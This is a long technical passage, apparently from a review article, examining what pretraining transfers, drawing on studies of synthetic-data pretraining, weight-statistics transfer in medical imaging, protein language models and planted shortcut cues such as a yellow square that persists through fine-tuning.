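Pretraining on deleting duplicates did almost as well as LIME, and better on average than pretraining on operations that Krishna and colleagues had designed for summarising. It achieved an average of 65% of the gain from ordinary pretraining, but this share ranged from about 80% on the summaries and the two query benchmarks to roughly half on SQuAD and code and 44% on chemistry. Ordinary pretraining gained only 4.6 points on code and 3.9 on chemistry, so a small change in score on either benchmark would change its share a lot. Wu and colleagues call the share a "meaningless linear scale" and say it does not show that synthetic pretraining is useful in practice.

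The difference between the two simple tasks is clearest on SQuAD, where the score is 26.1% after pretraining on Identity and 48.3% after Set. Identity only requires a network to keep its place as it copies a string, while Set requires it to delete duplicates, so it must also check whether each symbol has appeared before. Readers often look for an answer in a passage by first finding the question's words there, so Set may have taught a computation that SQuAD needs.

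The baselines also affect the results. For the summaries, Wu and colleagues used a later release of T5 because the original had trained on all of the CNN/DailyMail training examples. If Krishna and colleagues used the original, as seems likely, their official T5 had an unfair advantage, and they underestimated the share of the pretraining gain that pretraining on nonsense preserved. Wu and colleagues' randomly initialised model also scored 18.9 on this benchmark, compared with 9.9 in the earlier paper. They attribute the difference to the choice of optimiser, and they matched the earlier results when they switched to the optimiser used there. So changing the optimiser alone can provide about nine points of what the earlier comparison counted as a gain from pretraining.

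They then removed even what the network had learned from Set. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the entries in each pretrained weight matrix, then filled a new matrix of the same size with random numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For example, a matrix with the entries −1, 2, 2 and 5 would be replaced by four random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The new network has the same weight statistics as the old one, but its individual weights are random, so it retains none of the learned features.

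This start kept 39% of the ordinary gain on average. With the statistics from Set, the network scored 29.8 on the summaries and 66.6 on MTOP, about two thirds of the ordinary gain on each. The scale of each matrix mattered separately, since most of the benefit usually disappeared when Wu and colleagues used a single standard deviation for all the ordinary weights. With the values from LIME, the network then scored 15.5 on the summaries, worse than with the default random start.

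Wu and colleagues also found that one setting had a large effect by itself. A transformer rescales its signals before each attention layer, the part of the network that determines which earlier symbols to draw on. In T5 this scaling factor starts at 1.0, and pretraining had lowered it below 0.4 in most layers. They set it to 0.2 everywhere and initialized the rest of the network randomly as usual. This raised the summary score from 18.9 to 28.2 and the MTOP score from 38.6 to 56.4, but barely changed the code and chemistry scores. One plausible reason is that attention within a text compares pairs of rescaled signals, so a factor of 0.2 shrinks the comparisons to 0.04 of their usual size. Attention then starts out spread evenly instead of concentrated on arbitrary symbols.

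These results are strong evidence that part of the pretraining gain comes from easier optimisation, and other researchers have run similar tests on vision and protein models. But the results leave most of the average gain unexplained, and real text still has advantages over synthetic data. T5-small did better after 10,000 training steps on Wikipedia than after 10,000 steps on Set or 30,000 on LIME. Pretraining on real text also led to better performance on code and chemistry tasks than pretraining on any of the synthetic tasks, even though knowledge of English should help little there. The model apparently learns something general from text that it doesn't learn from the synthetic tasks, and this need not be facts about the world.

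### Proteins, program code and nested words

Random strings have no structure, so pretraining on them cannot test whether structure without meaning is enough to raise benchmark performance. In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) pretrained copies of RoBERTa-base to fill in hidden symbols in several kinds of data, including amino acid sequences from proteins, Java code without its comments, and text in Kannada, a language of south-western India. They then fine-tuned each copy on eight English tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

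They also built an artificial language. At each step, a program either writes a new word or repeats the most recent word that does not yet have a partner. This produces nested pairs, like brackets, of English words that carry no meaning. The table gives the average over all eight tasks and two individual results: a correlation with human judgments of sentence similarity, and a score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

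| Source data | Average | Sentence similarity | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Amino acids | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Java code | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Nested words | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Kannada | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

Proteins and Java code have plenty of structure, but pretraining on them helped less on average than pretraining on random words. The nested words helped almost as much as a real foreign language, and on sentence similarity they matched English. Chiang and Lee infer that the network learned to handle hierarchy and long-range dependencies. For sentence similarity, it may be enough that the network learned to find an earlier copy of a word, since similar sentences tend to share words. It had to learn this because every word in the nested data has a partner.

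Proteins use a very small alphabet, but that doesn't explain the protein model's failure. Chiang and Lee tested the effect of a small vocabulary by cutting the artificial language to 50 words, and its average score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. It recovered to 0.62 when they used what the network had learned about those 50 words as the starting point for all the others, but the same change did not fix the protein model. They fine-tuned every model with the same single random seed, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

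The pattern extends beyond language tasks. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns to act from a fixed record of past decisions. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which pretraining on natural language helped with this. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that also got benefits from random Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the benefit from text may not come from general knowledge. The paper also cites a vision transformer that was pretrained on altered copies of a single fractal image and, after fine-tuning, matched models pretrained on ImageNet.

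### The case that such data teach something real

The pretraining data in these experiments have no meaning, but the tasks still require computation. A network that learns to match brackets has to keep track of which ones are still open, and it could reuse that ability on English or code. If so, the gain is real transfer, but of a skill rather than facts. The best evidence for this comes from procedural data, which a simple algorithm generates.

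In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on one procedural task each, then fine-tuned them on tests of a single ability. In the Haystack test, the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall which symbol was paired with a given one. Networks that had first learned to match nested brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with 11% for networks trained from scratch. The gain disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each pretraining sequence. Shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol appears, so the gain must have come from the order of the symbols.

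They also shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This is stricter than Wu and colleagues' statistics test because it keeps every value and changes only its position. The table combines their figures with one from an earlier, shorter paper by the same five researchers (Shinnick and colleagues), who also tested whether the network could predict the last word of an extract from a simple story. All figures are accuracies after fine-tuning.

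| Target task | Pretrained weights | Same weights, shuffled | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Addition, digits reversed | 90.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Last word of a story extract | 41.6% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

Shuffling the pretrained weights removed nearly all of the gain on Haystack and ordinary addition, so the network must have carried over specific learned structure. The sorting task kept about 70% of its gain after shuffling. The result for reversed addition is unclear because accuracy varied by more than 20 points between runs. On story prediction, the table's only natural-language test, the gain was small, and about two thirds of it remained after shuffling. Jiang and colleagues conclude that rescaled weights cannot explain the benefits of procedural pretraining, but their evidence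 supports this for some of the algorithmic tasks and not for language.

The useful structure was often in one part of the network. Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Networks that had learned to copy strings reached only 19% on Haystack when the researchers transferred every layer, but 99% when they transferred only the attention layers and gave the MLP layers new random weights. So the attention layers had learned something useful for Haystack from the copying task, while transferring the MLP weights as well hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps merely by making attention more selective. They made some attention units in an untrained network equally selective, and this did not reproduce the gain.

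To see whether the benefit lasts, the researchers gave larger models a short procedural warm-up and then ordinary pretraining on text or code. They reset the part of the network that stores individual words, so the models could not carry over vocabulary. After about two million tokens of procedural data (a token is a word or part of one), a model needed only 55% of the usual web text to predict text equally well. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics problems, which took about ten million procedural tokens. The largest model, which at 1.3 billion weights is small by current standards, needed 66% of the web text.

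In these models, most of the benefit came from the MLP layers for natural language and from the attention layers for pure code. This is puzzling, because many researchers think MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contain none. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the shuffling test on the larger models, so better-scaled weights may still account for much of the improvement on language.

### Source data that make the target task harder

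Many source tasks hurt performance on the target task, though one might expect almost any of them to help a little if pretraining only put the weights on a better scale. Jiang and colleagues' small transformers reached 82.7% on sorting from scratch, but only 19.9% after learning to copy strings and 16.7% after learning to reverse them. These source tasks look closely related to sorting, since all three output the same symbols in some order. When the researchers transferred only the attention layers from the copying networks, sorting rose to 91.3%, so here too those layers did not cause the drop.

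Whether a pretraining source helps also depends on the target task. Pretraining on nested brackets raised scores on Haystack from 11% to 98% but lowered them on reversed addition from 76.4% to 35.7%. Pretraining on copying gave 46% of the gain from ordinary pretraining in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered story prediction scores from 40.2% to 37.9% in Shinnick and colleagues' experiments.

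Learning the source task well doesn't guarantee better performance on the target task. Krishna and colleagues also pretrained a separate network on each of their 21 operations. Thirteen of these networks solved their operation more than 98% of the time but then did worse on CNN/DailyMail than a randomly initialized network. Most fell short by only a point or two, which could be chance, but the network that had learned to find the largest number scored 6.5, compared with 9.9 for the randomly initialized one.

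Pretraining on real data from the wrong domain can also hurt. Chiang and Lee's protein model did worse than an untrained one on grammaticality and on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Pretraining on Java code lowered the grammaticality score from 0.13 to 0.02, although programming languages have strict grammars. These results are hard to explain if pretraining improves optimisation in general. They fit better with the view that it leaves specific biases in the weights, which may or may not help with the target task.

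### Benchmarks that need the content

Pretraining on nonsense keeps the largest share of the gain where the model can build much of its answer from the input. Krishna and colleagues note that copying the first three sentences of a news article makes a good summary on some datasets. Reference summaries in XSum and Rotten Tomatoes are much shorter, at about 30 tokens, which leaves less room for copied sentences. Pretraining on nonsense kept only 37% of the gain there. SQuAD is an intermediate case because the answer is in the passage and matching words helps a model find it, but even LIME scored 27 points below ordinary pretraining.

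In Chiang and Lee's experiments, only English pretraining clearly raised models' scores on judging whether an English sentence is grammatical. Even pretraining on Kannada did not help. The task requires knowledge of English grammar, which the model evidently could not learn from the 8,500 fine-tuning examples alone.

Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, compared different kinds of language knowledge in one small model. They pretrained it on artificial bracket languages and then retrained only part of it on simple English stories. They tested it on questions with a missing word and two possible answers, such as whether someone ate breakfast "before" or "after" going to school. The score is the model's log-probability for the right answer minus its log-probability for the wrong one, so zero means no preference.

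The best bracket-trained model averaged 0.23, and the same network trained on English from scratch averaged 0.44. On questions about emotions, the two scored −0.01 and 0.61. On prepositions they scored 0.48 and 0.94, so the bracket model had learned some grammar but little about how people feel. It did as well as the English model on synonyms and slightly better on ethics, but these comparisons are rough because each topic had only ten questions. The bracket model's failures show that structure learned from brackets is a poor substitute for English, but most of its weights stayed frozen while it learned English, so a fully retrained model might have caught up.

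The clearest case is a factual question without a passage, such as when two countries signed a treaty. If neither the question nor the fine-tuning data contain the answer, a network pretrained on three-letter nonsense can only guess, perhaps with help from the wording of the options. A large advantage for ordinary pretraining on such questions is good evidence of knowledge transfer, if the test items were not in the pretraining data. Procedural warm-up adds little on such questions. It raised the accuracy of one of Jiang and colleagues' models from 37.3% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and both versions of that model had also trained on ordinary text.

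## Keeping the pretrained weight statistics and discarding the features

Wu and colleagues kept part of the pretraining gain on language tasks by copying only the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Three years earlier, researchers had tried this on medical images. Developers of medical systems often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, although chest X-rays look nothing like ImageNet photographs. If a network with the pretrained weight statistics but none of the pretrained features does as well as the fully pretrained network, the higher score did not require those features.

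### Why the scale of the weights matters

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has *n* inputs and its weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The sum then has an average squared size of *n*σ² times that of the inputs. Most image networks replace negative sums with zero, which halves this. One layer therefore multiplies the average squared signal by

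*n*σ² / 2

and the factor compounds with depth. Over 50 layers, a factor of 0.8 reduces the squared signal to about a 70,000th of its size, and a factor of 1.2 makes it about 9,000 times larger. The error signals that training uses to adjust the weights shrink or grow in much the same way. Kaiming initialisation, a common random start, sets σ² to 2/*n* so that the factor is 1.

Many networks also rescale the signals after each layer, which stops them from vanishing or exploding. In these networks, the size of the weights still affects how fast they change during training. Doubling all the weights in a layer doesn't change its rescaled output, but it halves the gradient. A step of ordinary gradient descent then changes the weights by only a quarter as much in proportion to their size. The size of the pretrained weights therefore affects each layer's effective learning rate, whether or not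 their features are useful.

Wu and colleagues fill each layer with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but discards the features. For example, the first layer of an ImageNet network contains striped patterns of weights, known as Gabor filters, that respond to edges at particular angles. The random weights have the same overall size but no stripes.

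### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

*Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) compared pretrained and random initial weights on two large medical datasets. The first has about 250,000 training photographs of the back of the eye, for detecting diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist. The second, CheXpert, has 223,000 chest X-rays, for detecting five conditions. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing.

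Two of the six networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were standard ImageNet designs. The other four were simpler convolutional networks, named CBR in the paper. The table gives retinal results for four of the six, along with how often each network's top five ImageNet guesses included the right label.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet, top five | Retina, random start | Retina, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
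| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 93.9% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 77.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 73.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by only 0.3 points and did not improve the simple networks in the table. CBR-Tiny was far worse than the large networks on ImageNet but came within a point of them on the retinal task, so performance on the source task was a poor guide to performance on the target task.

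On the chest X-rays, pretraining improved results for fluid in the lungs. It raised CBR-Tiny from 84.9% to 89.8% and a larger simple network from 84.8% to 89.6%, while repeated runs differed by only about a point. Raghu and colleagues again conclude that transfer does not help significantly, which is fair for most of the conditions but not for this one.

Pretraining helped ResNet-50 more when there was less data. With only 5,000 retinal images, it raised ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%, while the AUCs of two simple networks, both 93.6% without pretraining, rose to 93.9% and 93.7%. Raghu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to network size, since ResNet-50 is much too large for 5,000 images and did worse than the simple networks when trained from scratch. However, the pretrained ResNet-50 did better than either simple network, so pretraining did more than make up for its excess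 size.

The clearest benefit of pretraining was speed. ResNet-50 learned the retinal task and four of the five chest conditions faster from the pretrained statistics than from an ordinary random start. Shuffling the pretrained weights gave about the same speed. The effect was weaker in the smaller networks, probably because they have fewer layers.

Features also sped up training, mainly those in the lowest layers. Copying the pretrained weights of the first layer alone gave the largest speed-up of any single part of the network. But Raghu and colleagues got the same effect by filling that layer with Gabor filters, which are generated from a formula. So some of what a network learns from a million photographs is general image structure that can be specified without training on any.

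Their appendix also reports how well ResNet-50 did at the end of training with smaller amounts of retinal data.

| Training images | Random start | Pretrained statistics only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the pretrained weight statistics alone produced 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from transfer learning, or 73%. With 100,000 images, there was almost no gain.

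### Dividing a gain into two parts

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, applied this comparison to more datasets and newer networks. They trained each network from three starts: random initialisation (RI), the pretrained statistics alone (statistics transfer, ST), and the pretrained weights themselves (weight transfer, WT). The gain from pretraining then has two parts:

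WT − RI = (ST − RI) + (WT − ST)

The share due to statistics is (ST − RI) / (WT − RI).

The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and two vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-T. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. DeiT-S has almost no built-in assumptions about images, while Swin-T restores some of the assumptions in convolutional networks, such as that nearby pixels should be processed together.

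The five datasets were APTOS2019 (diabetic eye disease), DDSM (mammograms), ISIC 2019 (skin lesions), CheXpert, and Camelyon (lymph node tissue). Each score is the average of five runs. The scores are AUCs written as decimals, except for APTOS2019 and ISIC. The APTOS2019 score is agreement with the correct grade, corrected for chance. The ISIC score is recall, the share of cases of a category that the network finds.

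| Dataset | Images | Network | RI | ST | WT | Share due to statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | 3,662 | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 18% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 7% |
| DDSM | 10,239 | DeiT-S | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | −29% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 37% |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 13% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | −22% |
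| CheXpert | 224,316 | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | −12% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | −50% |
| Camelyon | 327,680 | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | −12% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 92% |

For DeiT-S on APTOS2019, the statistics account for 0.037 of the 0.210 gain, or 18%. This estimate is fairly stable, since moving the average of the ST runs up or down by their standard deviation of 0.016 changes the share only to 25% or 10%.

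For ResNet-50 on Camelyon, the statistics account for 0.011 of the 0.012 gain, or 92%, but the standard deviations of the three scores are between 0.003 and 0.008. Lowering the WT average by 0.003 would change the share to 122%, and raising it by 0.003 would change it to 73%. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, though the data are compatible with the features contributing nothing here.

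A negative share means that the pretrained statistics without the features did worse than the ordinary random start. This happened in nine of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, including four of the five for Inception-v3, whose score on APTOS2019 fell from 0.835 to 0.796. One possible reason is that the spread of the weights in a pretrained layer suits the patterns in those weights, so independent random numbers with the same spread may pass on signals that are too weak or too strong.

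Only one of the 20 shares is above 40%, the uncertain one for ResNet-50 on Camelyon. Matsoukas and colleagues say that the convolutional networks' small gains on the two largest datasets come largely from the statistics. Their scores support this only for ResNet-50 on Camelyon, since ST did no better than RI in the other three combinations of network and dataset.

The rest of the gain, WT − ST, is called feature reuse. It includes everything that depends on the arrangement of the weights, including useful features, general computations and shortcuts. A feature that responded to a hospital's markings on an X-ray would count too.

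### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

Raghu and colleagues found little benefit from pretrained features, while Matsoukas and colleagues found a large one. Much of the difference comes from the amount of target data. Raghu and colleagues' main results used more than 200,000 images, enough for a network to learn from scratch. Their smaller experiments agree with the later paper. The gain from pretraining ResNet-50 shrank as the data grew, from 2.4 points at 5,000 images to 1.5 at 10,000 and 0.4 at 50,000. Pretraining also clearly helped ResNet-50 on APTOS2019, which covers the same disease as their retinal data with similar photographs but has fewer than 4,000 images.

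The distance between the source and target images may also matter. Matsoukas and colleagues estimated it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a trained network computes for two sets of images. ISIC was the closest to ImageNet at 141, and Camelyon was the furthest at 202. ResNet-50 gained 0.131 on ISIC but only 0.043 on APTOS2019, which has a seventh as many images, so the amount of data cannot be the only factor. However, these gains are measured with different metrics. The two largest datasets are also the two furthest from ImageNet, and with only five datasets, it is hard to separate the effects of size and distance.

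Architecture has the clearest effect, since all four networks trained on the same images. On CheXpert, pretraining raised DeiT-S's score by 0.052 and ResNet-50's by only 0.004. DeiT-S had more room to improve, scoring 0.740 from scratch compared with 0.796 for ResNet-50, and it still scored slightly lower after pretraining.

Matsoukas and colleagues also found which features DeiT-S was reusing. They copied the pretrained weights into the early blocks of layers and gave the later blocks only the statistics. Performance jumped once the first few blocks had the pretrained weights, and in a separate test the first five of the 12 blocks did about as well as the whole network. With the pretrained weights, the early layers combined both nearby and distant patches. When the network started from the statistics alone, it never learned to focus on nearby patches. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50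 do this by design, which helps explain why ResNet-50 gained less.

This is real transfer, but much of what DeiT-S carried over seems to be a general rule about images. The transformer's larger gain is therefore not evidence that it learned more about disease from ImageNet.

Differences in training settings may explain why pretrained weight statistics helped more in the earlier paper. Raghu and colleagues used fixed, standard settings, while Matsoukas and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each initialization and used one three times as high for random initialization as for the others. If pretrained statistics help partly by improving the effective learning rate, this tuning would remove some of their advantage. Matsoukas and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from each training run, so an initialization that only sped up training would gain little in the final score.

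### Shuffled pictures

Statistics transfer removes the features from the network. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) instead altered the target images to remove the shapes that such features respond to. They cut each image into equal squares and shuffled them, testing progressively smaller squares down to single pixels. In the most extreme version, they also moved the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. The shuffled image contains the same values as the original, but a feature that detects edges or wheels is useless on it.

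"What is being transferred in transfer learning?" fine-tuned an ImageNet network on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings, and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. The images were cut into squares, and the squares were shuffled. On the photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's relative advantage in accuracy shrank as the squares became smaller, as one would expect if the advantage came from visual features. On the line drawings, the advantage did not shrink in this way, so something other than visual features must have helped.

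The pretrained network, however, learned the training images about as quickly when they were shuffled, while the randomly initialised network became much slower as the squares shrank. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that the pretrained network's speed does not depend on feature reuse, and they attribute it to "low-level statistics" of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Pixel values were all that remained in the shuffled images, but well-scaled weights could speed up training even if the network had learned nothing about pixel values.

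They also fine-tuned copies of the network saved at different points in pretraining. Training speed improved little with copies from after the tenth pass through ImageNet, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept rising until about the 60th. Speed and accuracy therefore seem to come from different things that a network acquires in pretraining. ImageNet accuracy also jumped at the 30th and 60th passes, when the learning rate dropped, but copies from just after each jump transferred hardly better than copies from just before it.

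Direct comparisons of features can be hard to interpret. Neyshabur and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same images, on ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays. In one of the middle groups of layers, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had a similarity of 0.61, while two trained from scratch had a similarity of 0.0004. Neyshabur and colleagues take this as evidence that the fine-tuned networks reuse the same features. But Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layer of ResNet-50 stays close to its starting point even when that start is random, so a feature can survive fine-tuning because training changes its layer little, even if the feature doesn't help. Matsoukas and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment and found that convolutional networks learned fairly similar features from different starts,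 so the near-zero similarity between networks trained from scratch may not hold generally.

### Protein models and the test of scale

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of these chains. Biologists use its internal representations to predict properties such as the temperature at which a protein loses its shape. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) tested whether these predictions improve because the model has learned the biology needed to make them.

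"Feature Reuse and Scaling: Understanding Transfer Learning with Protein Language Models" froze each model, trained a simple linear model on its representations, and compared the result with three baselines: the raw amino acid sequence, the same network with random weights, and the same network with its pretrained weights shuffled. If the target task needs the information that pretraining supplies, the score should beat these baselines and also improve with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining.

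The table gives their results for CARP, a family of convolutional protein models. The baselines with random and shuffled weights use the largest model. The scores are accuracy for local structure and rank correlation with measured values for the other tasks. GB1 is a small protein domain for which researchers have measured the effects of many mutations.

| Target task | Raw sequence | Random weights | Shuffled weights | 38 million weights | 76 million | 640 million |
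|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local structure | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GB1, trained on weak variants, tested on strong | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GB1, trained on one or two mutations, tested on more | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Only three of the ten tasks, those on local structure, met every condition. On five others, pretrained models beat all the baselines, but deeper layers and longer pretraining did not reliably help. Performance on these five usually levelled off within the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. On the first GB1 task in the table, a model 17 times as large did no better. Li and colleagues infer that these tasks use simple features that the model learns early in pretraining.

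They found no benefit from pretraining on the remaining two tasks. One was the second GB1 task in the table, which had only about 400 training examples. The other required a model trained on single mutations to predict whether a virus with several mutations would still work. The evidence for that task is weak. The largest CARP model scored 0.43 with pretrained weights and 0.21 with random ones, but the random score varied by about 0.12 across only three seeds.

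The shuffled baseline also tests something different here. In the medical experiments, well-scaled weights could make the network easier to train. Li and colleagues kept the network frozen, so their shuffled weights could only show whether a random network of that scale produces useful representations. It usually did not, but this does not show how much scale would help in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also use information that a linear model misses. On a related task with the same virus, the largest CARP model scored 0.68 when frozen, and Li and colleagues cite a score of 0.81 for a fully fine-tuned version.

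Performance on three of the five tasks improved with model size. Li and colleagues play this down because random networks also improved with size on two of them, by proportions they describe as similar. Their figures for melting temperature don't support this. In ESM, a family of transformers, the scores of random networks rose from 0.36 to 0.38 as the networks grew from 43 to 670 million weights, while those of pretrained networks rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

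Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) later also found, in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, that larger models do not necessarily outperform smaller ones. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report that beyond a certain size, models get worse at predicting the effects of mutations from the probability they assign to a sequence.

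Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, give a reason why the last layer can be misleading. They tested every layer of 13 models on up to 15 tasks, and the last layer was the best in only 21% of cases. Performance on tasks about single amino acids, which resemble the pretraining task, improved steadily with depth, while performance on tasks about whole proteins usually peaked at an earlier layer. When they fine-tuned one model on six whole-protein tasks, its performance on them generally rose with each layer, but it became worse at predicting hidden amino acids. Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, made use of the middle layers by taking a model's prediction from the first layer with high enough confidence. This raised scores on non-structural tasks by 0.4 to 7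 points.

The choice of layer affects the test of scale. Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes at their last layer, while Joeres and colleagues compared them at their best layer and found that most scores rose with size. On GB1, the correlation between predicted and measured values rose from 0.58 for a model with 8 million weights to 0.79 for one with 3 billion. Larger models may therefore contain more useful information about GB1 than their last-layer scores suggest. But they also give the linear model more numbers to fit and more layers to choose from, which could raise scores on its own. The comparison didn't include random networks of the same sizes to measure that effect.

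## Planted shortcuts traced through fine-tuning

Matsoukas and colleagues' comparison can't separate reused core features from reused shortcuts. Researchers can trace a shortcut separately by planting it. They add a cue to the source data so that it predicts a label there, pretrain a network on those data, and fine-tune it on target data in which the cue is absent or predicts nothing. Then they add the cue to test inputs and check whether the predictions follow it. They repeat the procedure with a network pretrained without the cue, because any unfamiliar mark on a picture can cause some errors.

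### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a planted cue can survive fine-tuning. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. After each example, gradient descent changes the weights by

change in weights = −(learning rate) × (prediction − label) × (input values)

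Suppose one input value records whether a picture contains a yellow square, and no target picture contains one. That value is zero throughout fine-tuning, so its weight never changes, and the classifier responds to yellow squares exactly as it did after pretraining. The same holds for any weighted combination of input values that equals zero in every target example. Such combinations always exist if there are fewer target examples than input values.

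This argument may not hold for a deep network, which uses the same weights for many patterns. Salman and colleagues tested this by pretraining ResNet-18 on ImageNet after adding a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, without changing any labels. They then fine-tuned the network on a range of standard image datasets, none of which contained the square. They measured the attack success rate, which is the probability that adding the square makes the network misclassify a picture it otherwise classifies correctly. This measure comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data.

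When they retrained only the last layer, this rate was higher on every target dataset they tried than it was for a network with clean source data. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. They also tried other architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With full fine-tuning, all were less affected by the square than ResNet-18, so the main results may overstate how much of a shortcut usually survives.

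Adding the square to more dog pictures made the source network more sensitive to it, but the fine-tuned networks showed no such trend. A source model's sensitivity to a cue therefore poorly predicts how much of that sensitivity remains after fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues then put the square on random target pictures from every class, so that it did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning on these pictures corrected the shortcut, but some of it remained when the lower layers were frozen. The target datasets ranged from 2,040 training pictures of flowers to 75,750 of food, but they also differed in many other ways, and Salman and colleagues did not vary size on its own.

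They also tested naturally occurring cues. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. After fine-tuning on 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people, the network was still highly sensitive to people in test pictures, even when all its weights could change during fine-tuning.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell young faces from old ones. Of the 5,000 young faces in the source data, 4,000 were women, and of the 5,000 old faces, 4,000 were men. They then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of young men, young women, old men and old women. It remained more sensitive to gender than a network trained on balanced source data, again even with full fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the yellow square experiment, because the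 target data included both genders and gender was uncorrelated with age.

Ordinary ImageNet pretraining also leaves similar shortcuts in fine-tuned networks, even when nobody plants them. Laying a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 images pushed fine-tuned networks' predictions towards particular classes but did not affect networks trained from scratch.

None of these experiments shows a shortcut raising a benchmark score. The yellow square does not occur in the target test sets, so relying on it does not affect the scores there. A carried-over shortcut can raise the score only if the target benchmark contains the same correlation.

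### Correcting the cue with target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much target data it takes to override a pretrained model's bias. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, as men or women. They then fine-tuned all its weights separately for each of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures per attribute. For comparison, they did the same with three networks first trained to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces, respectively. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, so a network that wrongly detects bags under the eyes more often in men has a negative score.

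The network pretrained on gender was more biased than each of the other three on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not on the remaining seven of the 11 attributes. A regression linked inherited bias to how strongly the attribute correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and how hard it was to learn compared with gender. The link with difficulty is another example of simplicity bias, since a network that already recognises gender can use it in place of an attribute that is harder to learn. The regression had only 22 observations, so its estimates are imprecise, at 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for difficulty (0.27 to 2.34).

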